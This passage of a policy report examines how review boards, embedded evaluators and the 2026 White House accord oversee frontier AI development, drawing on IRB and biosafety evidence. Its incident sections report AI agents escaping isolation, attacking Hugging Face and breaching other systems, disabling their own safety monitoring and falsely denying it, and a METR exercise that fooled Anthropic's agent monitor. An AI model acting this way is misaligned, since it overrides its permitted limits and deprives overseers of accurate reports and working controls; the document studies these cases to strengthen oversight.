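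| Decision rules | Binding decisions | Managers can't ignore an unwelcome one | Advice | Managers may consult it earlier, and a mistaken board does less damage |
| Resources | Its own staff and guaranteed funds | It can investigate, and the company can't starve it | The company's staff and budget | It costs less and avoids repeating work |

Microsoft had an internal committee that advised its leaders. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and is funded by a trust that Meta set up with an initial $130 million. The board shows that a company can bind itself, but restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, while delaying a frontier model could cost billions of dollars.

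An advisory board can fail completely because the company can bypass it. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its 11 members resigned. Their resignations drew attention to the plan but left Axon effectively without a board.

The most important feature of a committee that reviews frontier models is probably the power to make binding decisions. The second priority is having someone other than the chief executive appoint its members. If both are in place, making the committee a separate legal entity matters less, because even an independent board is useless if it first learns about a model on launch day.

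### Google's council, 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on AI ethics. The council had eight members, was due to meet four times that year and had no power to stop anything. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

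The council never reviewed a project, so its failure is little evidence of whether outsiders can judge AI risk, but it does illustrate problems with membership and legal structure. Google apparently chose the members for a range of political and professional views without first checking that its own staff would accept them, and it could abolish the council as easily as it had created it. A contract or trust would have protected the council, but would also have left Google with a board many of its employees refused to work with. Choosing members for technical expertise in a defined kind of risk would probably cause fewer arguments than choosing them to represent society.

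### Microsoft's test in India, 2022

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of their most capable models. In India in late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4, then unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't waited for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that they had and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

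OpenAI's directors learned about the test by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found that only one of the additions had been approved.

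Here the review body had the right experts and was supposed to give its approval first, but nothing prevented an engineering team from running the model without it. A company could enforce this requirement by keeping a model's files locked until the committee has signed, much as a university can have its computing department enforce a limit. The term "small test" also needs a definition, because an engineer may not count a trial on a fraction of users in one country as a release, even though those users have the model.

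### Altman's dismissal, 2023

Altman's return to OpenAI after the staff revolt of November 2023, often cited as evidence that a company board can't stop a powerful chief executive, is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

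The directors gave a one-line reason for firing Altman, his lack of candour, and refused to elaborate even as most employees threatened to quit. Employees might have reacted differently to a specific warning backed by test results, so the case doesn't show that they would defend a chief executive against a board that had found a dangerous model.

If Hagey is right, though, the lack of candour was partly about safety approvals. A board can't oversee those approvals if it can't trust what it's told about them, whatever the official reason for a dismissal.

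The employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft, the main investor, had offered to hire anyone who left. Before a board dismisses a chief executive, it needs to know how staff and investors will react. A narrower power, such as holding back one model for a month, gives them less reason to revolt, so the California memorandum may prove more useful than the power to dismiss.

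### Access against independence

The best argument for internal review is access. Employees can test a model weeks before outsiders get it, in versions without the usual refusals, and can read its reasoning. Outside auditors and embedded assessors can get some of this access, but on terms the company negotiates. Employees also understand the training methods well enough to suspect a result that looks too good, and they can act fast. OpenAI began restricting work on Astra the day after it concluded the model might be Critical, while a Chinese ethics committee normally has 30 days to decide.

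However, the reviewers have a stake in the answer. Employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI commonly hold shares, and at Anthropic's initial valuation, a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion. A reviewer at OpenAI also depends on the chief executive to renew the appointment each year, and might not be reappointed after repeatedly recommending delay. The group can therefore become more agreeable over time without anyone breaking a rule.

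OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the people applying them would be losing customers to that rival.

OpenAI could easily send the Safety and Security Committee every recommendation that the chief executive rejects, along with the reasons, and let the committee appoint the advisory group's members. Extending the committee's explicit stop power from releases to internal use and large training runs would be harder, because it would slow research as well as sales. It would also cover accidents like the one in July, when models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A power to halt releases would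 have made no difference in that case.

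## Checking the work after approval

A board approves a project as the applicants described it, but frontier projects soon stop matching the description. Developers fine-tune their models, connect them to new software and give them new permissions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that companies keep updating the environments where their models train and work. A test showing that a model is safe on an isolated machine is out of date once the model can use a browser.

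A model can also do harm before anyone formally decides to release it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have mostly tested the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that a company is about to release. Such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

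### The incidents of 2026

In that attack, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and also evaded the company's monitoring. Anthropic later disclosed three cases, which it had missed at first, in which its models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into other organisations' systems. A Meta model reportedly did something similar. The Anthropic and Meta models got out because somebody had set up the test environment wrongly, so a board that read only the plan for an isolated test would have found nothing to object to.

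OpenAI has since published many more cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counts 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A board needs to know whether a delay like this happened because the company was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it.

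ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A board therefore can't rely on a monitor that the agent can change, or on the agent's account of what it did.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had wanted testing to go faster. If the report is right, people at the company saw some of the danger coming, but their warnings never reached anyone who would act on them.

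### The steps of continuing review

A board that wants to keep its approval up to date has five jobs:

1. **Regular reports.** The team reports on a fixed schedule, and asks before changing the model, its tools, its permissions or its computing budget.
2. **Conditions for reopening the decision.** The board lists in advance the events that suspend or narrow its approval, such as a new version of the model, a connection to a network or a test score above an agreed limit.
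3. **Inspection.** Somebody outside the team looks at the systems periodically, after any serious event, and sometimes without warning.
4. **Incident reports.** The team reports near misses as well as harm, and records when each incident began, when somebody noticed it and when the people affected found out.
5. **Protected channels.** Any member of staff can reach the board without going through a manager, and the employer can't punish them for it.

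Review after approval has to be much more frequent than in medicine. American IRBs normally recheck riskier studies once a year, as Chinese ethics committees do, but OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after pausing work on it. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. California's summaries of the risks of internal use are also quarterly, but they go to a state office that can't stop the work.

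A board can reopen a decision without stopping all work on a project. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says the company held back its largest run in August 2026 while letting smaller runs and tests continue. If a board did the same, researchers would have less reason to hide a bad result, because reporting it would stop one experiment instead of the whole project.

### Finding out what the team doesn't report

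The easiest evidence to get is in records kept by someone outside the team. The four European researchers whose agent rewrites training code planned to use about 2,400 chip-hours over 30 days, or 80 a day. If the university's computing department has counted 1,300 hours after ten days instead of 800, the board knows the project has changed before anyone mentions it, though the count doesn't show why.

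Reading the agent's logs might reveal whether it tried something forbidden. Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of its sessions. If the agent tried something forbidden in 50 sessions, the chance that they see at least one of those sessions is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If it tried only once, the chance is 5%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated violations, but it would probably miss a single break-in. To catch one, a company needs automatic monitors covering every session, and somebody has to check the monitors.

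In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure. An outsider testing the model through an ordinary customer connection could not have found it.

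Reviewers can learn things from staff that no log records. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell an on-site reviewer more than they would put in a formal report, including worries they haven't raised with management. But these conversations are harder to use as evidence, because a tip may be wrong and quoting it may reveal who gave it.

A company can also set up an internal audit team, which is standard in banks and other large firms. The team checks whether the firm's controls work, and it reports to the directors instead of to the managers who run the controls. Jonas Schuett, one of the three researchers behind the work on ethics boards, recommends such teams in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Schuett argues that auditors could find risk management that isn't working, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point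 for whistleblowers.

Helen Toner had to check GPT-4's safety approvals herself. An audit team would make that kind of check routinely, without needing to suspect anyone first.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. In AI, the last of these problems is probably the most serious. An auditor can easily confirm that a committee signed a form, but judging whether the committee understood the model takes the same rare skills as building it.

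### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They are meant to combine that access with an outsider's independence. METR worked up to this arrangement gradually. Developers who took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models and details of how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model before its release, but the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

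METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Outside investigators are poorly placed when they arrive after an incident and still have to negotiate access.

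The arrangement announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is more permanent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees of METR have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, though it can require redactions. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold none of its shares and not to depend on it financially. It also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on narrower terms.

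The first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could raise this doubt, as few outsiders could, because it had read a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data. The public learned of the doubt nearly four months after 15 July, which would be too late for a board deciding whether to let the work continue.

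Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so independent readers would especially want to see it. Redaction matters less to a company's own directors if they receive the full text.

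Anthropic has compared the METR team to bank examiners who work full-time inside a bank. The working conditions are similar, but federal law gives American bank examiners the right to be there, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR is at Anthropic because the company's chief executive promised to host evaluators, and the company can end the team's access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

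OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Each has a limited task:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What the company can redact | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
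| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes | As much of the company as the directors allow | Usually none; the auditors report to the directors | Nothing, in the directors' copy | The directors |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR's own reports, with no veto | Non-public information, though METR can disclose that it happened | Either side; no fixed end |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Runs out after four months |
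| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from the largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR's own findings, possibly after a delay | Confidential information | OpenAI controls the access; the first phase covers one run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons as the work proceeds, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | OpenAI controls the access |
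| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Runs out after six weeks |

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many records of past training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing and office costs.

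Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't have publicly described a model like those that attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI had released it. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee gets the complete findings, and Transluce can take a complaint to it directly. That gives the committee a source of information besides the company's executives.

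Apollo Research faces a different restriction, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo Research would have to find the gap in the logs or report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports but weakens one of the main advantages of working on site. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

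Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers making the same complaint. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to have a possible buyer as a client.

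OpenAI could reply that these are pilots. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. Evaluators also learn a good deal about a company's methods, so a company that limits their access isn't necessarily hiding bad news. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting those methods with company-managed devices, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They would have the company give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share.

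A more basic objection, from Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to certify compliance against. If a company reports good scores on alignment tests, its training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. This is a strong argument against treating an embedded assessor's report as a pass mark, but a weaker one against the March exercise at Anthropic, where METR only had to show that it could get past a monitor.

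### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board of directors. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that no one announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono considers it a largely positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

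The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

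According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies "committed" to the standards, but its wording about the committee meeting was less firm. The controls are supposed to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That kind of access is roughly what went wrong in July.

All of it is voluntary. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that starts work in March. The schedule also doesn't specify how much an auditor may see, who may read the report or what happens if a control fails. Because each company sets its own standards, one company's minimum could be well below another's.

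The companies have four weeks to hire auditors, but Charnock and colleagues warn that few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments. METR is already working with two of the six companies. Some of the other four companies may turn to large consulting or accounting firms, which have plenty of staff and experience auditing controls but less experience testing whether a model is deceiving them.

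OpenAI says its four assessments are part of keeping the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, so a company can probably satisfy the accord with much less than the employee-level access Altman promised. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

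Rubio-Licht also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen has in mind include a duty to fix whatever the testers find. The accord contains no such duty, and neither embedded programme gives an evaluator the power to order a stop. As a partial substitute, Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, that serious unresolved concerns go to the directors, and that the worst go to a government body if the directors fail to act.

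### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards, apparently called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wanted an American-led body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test advanced models.

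FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine them or bar them from the business. A similar body shared by AI developers could address several current weaknesses. It could give every developer the same minimum standard and definition of an incident, employ enough specialists that no evaluator depended on one company's goodwill, and let developers learn from each other's accidents without waiting months for a public disclosure.

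But FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve most of its rules. A broker who resigns to avoid a penalty generally has to stop trading. If the AI body has no legal backing, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models.

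## Measuring whether a board works

A board's meetings, approvals and refusals are easy to count, but the counts don't measure whether it prevents harm. If a board never refuses anything, it may be approving projects without scrutiny, or researchers may have learned not to bring it bad ones. A refusal rate of one in five could likewise come from careful review or confused review.

A clean safety record is weak evidence too. Suppose a university with no board would have a 1% chance of a serious AI accident each year. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without such an accident, so a useless board would probably look successful. SACHRP (2023) concluded that the harm IRBs avoid is hard to measure without something like a randomised trial, because better-educated researchers and greater openness may also have made studies safer.

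The counts can also be wrong. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes an organisation with eight IRBs. The organisation reported the total number of projects reviewed by all eight as the figure for each one, so its workload appeared eight times as large as it was.

Four questions are more useful:

1. Do the projects that need review reach the board?
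2. Does the board notice what is dangerous about them?
3. Do researchers change their plans as a result?
4. Do they then do what the board told them to do?

A board can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The University of Zurich's ethics committee noticed most of the problems with the Reddit experiment, but the researchers went ahead anyway.

### Whether projects reach the board

The best evidence on whether a board works comes from institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored research on biological weapons, surveyed every institution with a registered IBC and described the survey to Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007). He asked each institution for three years of minutes, which NIH's guidelines required it to release. For 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories, he then compared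 the minutes with public databases of federal grants.

Of the 100, 32 had no federal grants that seemed to need high containment. The minutes of the other 68 showed:

- review of every such grant at two institutions;
- review of at least half of them at 11;
- review of some, but less than half, at 28;
- review of none at 27.

Hammond was campaigning for tighter controls, and a missing record doesn't prove that no review took place. Most of the minutes didn't routinely name the organisms involved, so some reviews couldn't have been matched to a grant. But some committees clearly hadn't been working. By Hammond's account, Utah State University's committee had approved at least 48 projects before it first met. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) cites a separate 2010 survey in which nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for making sure that relevant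 experiments went to the committee.

A university could run Hammond's comparison on its own research. It could take 50 AI papers its staff published in the past year and check how many of the projects had a form on file with the board. This wouldn't work for a company, because its internal projects don't appear in any public database. An auditor would have to compile the list from the company's computing records, and even those might not show a small project that modified a downloaded model.

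### Whether the board notices the danger

GAO tested this directly in an undercover investigation, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The FDA considers this type of device a significant risk. The investigators sent their trial plan to three independent IRBs, private boards that review other organisations' research.

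Two of the boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the application mentioned. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, which ProPublica identified as Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast believed a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although a quick search of the agency's online database would have shown no clearance. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

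Three boards are too few to show that a third of IRBs would approve a fake study, and GAO had deliberately picked ones with light paperwork. But Coast had held a full board meeting, kept minutes and taken a vote, so a check of its procedures would have found little wrong with this review. Coast later closed, according to GAO's 2023 report.

The investigators also registered their own IRB, which consisted of a website and a mailbox. The health department then approved an assurance from the fake device company that named the fake IRB as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and they didn't check whether the information was true. Jordan's design for AI committees also relies on registration and assurances, so its federal office would need enough staff to check them.

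For an AI board, the nearest equivalent to the FDA claim is a team's statement that its starting model has no dangerous abilities. The board could check that statement against the developer's published test results.

Another way to test judgement is to give two boards the same proposal. Plous and Herzog (2001) did this with 50 American animal committees in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*. Each committee submitted three animal-behaviour projects it had recently reviewed, and a second committee reviewed them again, giving 150 pairs of decisions. The second committee could approve a project, approve it with conditions, defer it or reject it. The paired decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee had turned a project down, the other usually approved it.

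The second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because they knew that nothing depended on their answer. But *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a summary in the journal *Animal Welfare*, reports that this explained only part of the disagreement. The result is worrying for AI boards, which have less experience and vaguer categories. Reasonable people can differ about how to weigh animal suffering against the value of the research, as an animal committee must. But an AI board also has to answer factual questions, such as whether an agent could reach the internet from its test machine, and disagreement between two panels about those would be a more serious problem.

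### What delay measures

Several research teams have sent one study to many ethics boards and recorded how long each took. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked an observational study of patients with brain injuries. The median time to approval was 114 days, with a range of one to 535. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* followed a Canadian project through 16 boards, each with its own application form. The median was 42 days, with a range of four to 443.

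Long reviews don't seem to have been especially thorough. The Canadian boards mostly raised privacy and consent issues, along with minor administrative points that caused further delay. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies, and the changes the boards requested there also centred on the consent documents.

Boards aren't always to blame for delays. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) found in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* that 14 American sites took an average of 45 days to submit their applications for the same study and only 14 days to get approval. But the boards disagreed about how much scrutiny the study needed. Twelve gave it expedited review and two took it to a full meeting.

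An AI board should therefore record both its own time and the time applicants spend on its forms. A median of 114 days would be a serious delay in a field that moves as fast as AI. However, much of the variation in these studies comes from sending one project to many institutions under different national rules, which a company with a single board would not have to do.

### Whether researchers change their plans and keep to them

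A board can ask researchers whether its review influenced their designs, as Stanford did, but it can get firmer evidence by comparing the plan the team submitted, the plan the board approved, and the logs of what the team ran. Somebody then has to judge whether the changes reduced a real risk, because some changes don't. For example, Coast IRB only got its applicants to change the reading level of the consent form.

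Whether researchers follow a board's rules is harder to measure, because a board that looks for violations will find more of them. Hammond reports that in 2005 researchers at the University of Iowa altered the bacteria that cause tularemia, a dangerous infection, without permission. The example comes from a survey of biosafety committees' minutes, so a committee that kept no proper minutes would have seemed to have a better record.

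Government inspections don't fill this gap. GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. From 2010 to 2021, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) inspected an average of seven a year and the FDA an average of 133. The FDA found nothing serious enough for regulatory action in 96% of its inspections, while OHRP found violations by the IRB in 52% of its routine inspections. The FDA most often warned IRBs about poor minutes and missing written procedures.

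Neither agency had ever assessed how well IRBs protect people, although federal bodies had recommended doing so since 1998. GAO repeated the recommendation and suggested methods, including mock applications and audits by other boards. The health department consulted experts but, according to GAO, adopted no new approach. Congress first required IRBs in 1974, so an AI board that waits for a proven measure of effectiveness could wait a long time.

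### A screening calculation

The difficulty is partly arithmetic. The figures here are illustrative. A board receives 500 proposals a year, of which five are hazardous, and it flags 80% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the rest:

- It catches 5 × 0.8 = 4 hazardous projects and misses one.
- It wrongly flags 495 × 0.1 = 49.5 harmless projects, or about 50.

Only four of about 54 flagged projects are hazardous. Reviewers who see about a dozen false alarms for every real hazard may well stop taking the flags seriously.

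This board makes the right call on about 90% of proposals. A board that approved everything would be right on 99%, because 495 of the 500 are harmless. Overall accuracy is therefore a bad measure of a board that looks for rare hazards.

Suppose a specialist panel then reviews the flagged projects, recognising 90% of the hazardous ones it sees and wrongly stopping 10% of the harmless ones. The first stage takes three hours per project and the second takes 30. The table compares this process with one whose first stage is more cautious, flagging 95% of hazardous projects and 30% of harmless ones, and with one in which the specialists read every project.

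| Design | Hazardous projects caught, out of 5 | Harmless projects stopped | Share of stopped projects that are hazardous | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 4.0 | 50 | 7% | 1,500 |
| First stage, then specialists | 3.6 | 5 | 42% | 3,100 |
| Cautious first stage, then specialists | 4.3 | 15 | 22% | 6,100 |
| Specialists read everything | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 15,000 |

The second stage removes nine-tenths of the false alarms for about twice the work. But it can't recover the project the first stage missed, and it wrongly clears some of those the first stage caught. If a missed project could be catastrophic, the cautious first stage is probably worth its extra 3,000 hours. Having specialists read everything catches only slightly more and takes another 9,000 hours.

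The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may flag the same harmless project, for instance because its title mentions cyberattacks, and then more than five harmless projects would remain flagged.

A real board that caught four of five hazardous projects wouldn't know it had caught 80% of them, because nobody would tell it about the one it missed. Even if somebody later identified all five, that result would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

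### Tests for an AI board

**Planted proposals** are the most direct way to estimate the detection rate. Someone outside the board, such as a university's internal auditor, writes realistic applications that each contain a known hazard and submits them under the name of a researcher who has agreed to help. One might describe a test machine as isolated but mention in an appendix that it downloads software updates. Each application should have a nearly identical but harmless version, so that a board can't score well by flagging everything. Board members should know that some applications will be fake, but not which ones.

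If a board catches 24 of 30 hazards planted in fake applications, its true detection rate for hazards of that kind is probably between 61% and 92%. Few boards would have time to review 30 fake applications a year, so several universities might share a set and pool their results. Staff at a frontier company would recognize a fake training run, so an auditor there could instead remove a failed test from a copy of a real safeguards report and see whether the reviewers ask for it. Both methods test only for hazards that somebody has already thought of.

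**Parallel review** can give a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone missed. Two panels read the same applications without conferring, and each lists the hazards it finds. Suppose one panel lists eight, the other lists six, and four are on both lists. The second panel found half of the first panel's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards. Since it found six, there are probably about 12 in total. The panels found ten between them, which leaves about two that neither noticed. This estimate will be too low if the panels tend to miss the same hazards because they have similar training.

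**Predictions** test whether a board understands the systems it reviews. Before approving a project, the members write down the probability that the model will cross a stated capability threshold, then compare it with the test results. If they give 20 projects a 10% chance each, about two models should cross. If those estimates are right, the chance that seven or more cross is about one in 400, though it is higher if many of the projects used the same starting model. The board gets no test results for projects it refused, so it could be too pessimistic about those for years without finding out.

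**Records of overruled advice** show whether managers listen to reviewers who, like OpenAI's, can only advise. A useful public record would give the date, the advice, the decision and the reason, though sensitive entries could be published later. It should also include advice that reviewers softened after talking to management. Otherwise, a record with no overruled advice could mean that managers always follow advice or that reviewers recommend only what managers already want.

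Biology shows that the rules for such records need to be specific. In 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their IBC minutes, and none had supplied them six weeks later. Institutions must now post new minutes online, and according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH also publishes the names of committee members. But NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* says the guidelines don't prescribe how detailed minutes must be, so a committee could post a list of projects and votes without its reasoning.

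A board can publish its reasons without identifying individual reviewers. The biosafety committee at Main Line Health (2026), an American health system, decided to use initials instead of names in its minutes. This gives members little protection because NIH publishes their names, but an AI board could omit the initials too.

### Warning signs

Some signs that a board exists mainly for show are visible without any of these tests:

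- It advertises its speed, as Coast IRB did.
- It accepts claims that it could check in a few minutes.
- Its requests for changes are nearly all about wording and forms.
- Its minutes record votes but no questions or disagreements.
- It issues approvals without meeting. Hammond describes a company, AlphaVax, whose memo said that its committee "met and reviewed" a change in July 2006, more than three years after its last meeting.
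- Nobody can list the projects that should have come to it.
- It never finds out what happened after it approved a project.
- The people whose work it reviews can replace it or stop paying it.

The last sign is common but not conclusive. Undark reports that three companies run more than 1,000 IBCs for paying clients. Critics worry that a company known for refusing projects would lose business. An executive at one of the three companies replies that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation. Planted proposals could help settle the disagreement.

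A board can also learn to avoid the signs without getting any better, for example by asking a pointless question at every meeting so that the minutes show discussion. SACHRP warns that formal performance measures can have the same effect, and compares it to schools teaching to the test. Changing how boards are tested from year to year would make this harder to do.

A failing board can sometimes recover. In 2007 NIH decided that Virginia Tech's IBC wasn't working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, told Undark that researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". While seeking tenure, which required the approval of senior colleagues, Adelman sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough. Adelman came to believe that the committees can be effective if they have a committed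 chair and strong support from the university.

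## Research outside any board's reach

Virginia Tech's biosafety committee could go back and review the projects it had neglected because they were on its own campus. A good deal of AGI research has never been under any committee's authority, so no committee can do the same for it.

### Companies with no duty to submit

Stanford HAI listed 95 notable models for 2025, 30 of them from China. China is the only large producer whose law can require a committee to approve a project before it starts. Most of the other 65 models, about two-thirds of the total, were not subject to any such law. The share that needed no approval is probably higher, because China's rules cover only work that may pose an ethical risk.

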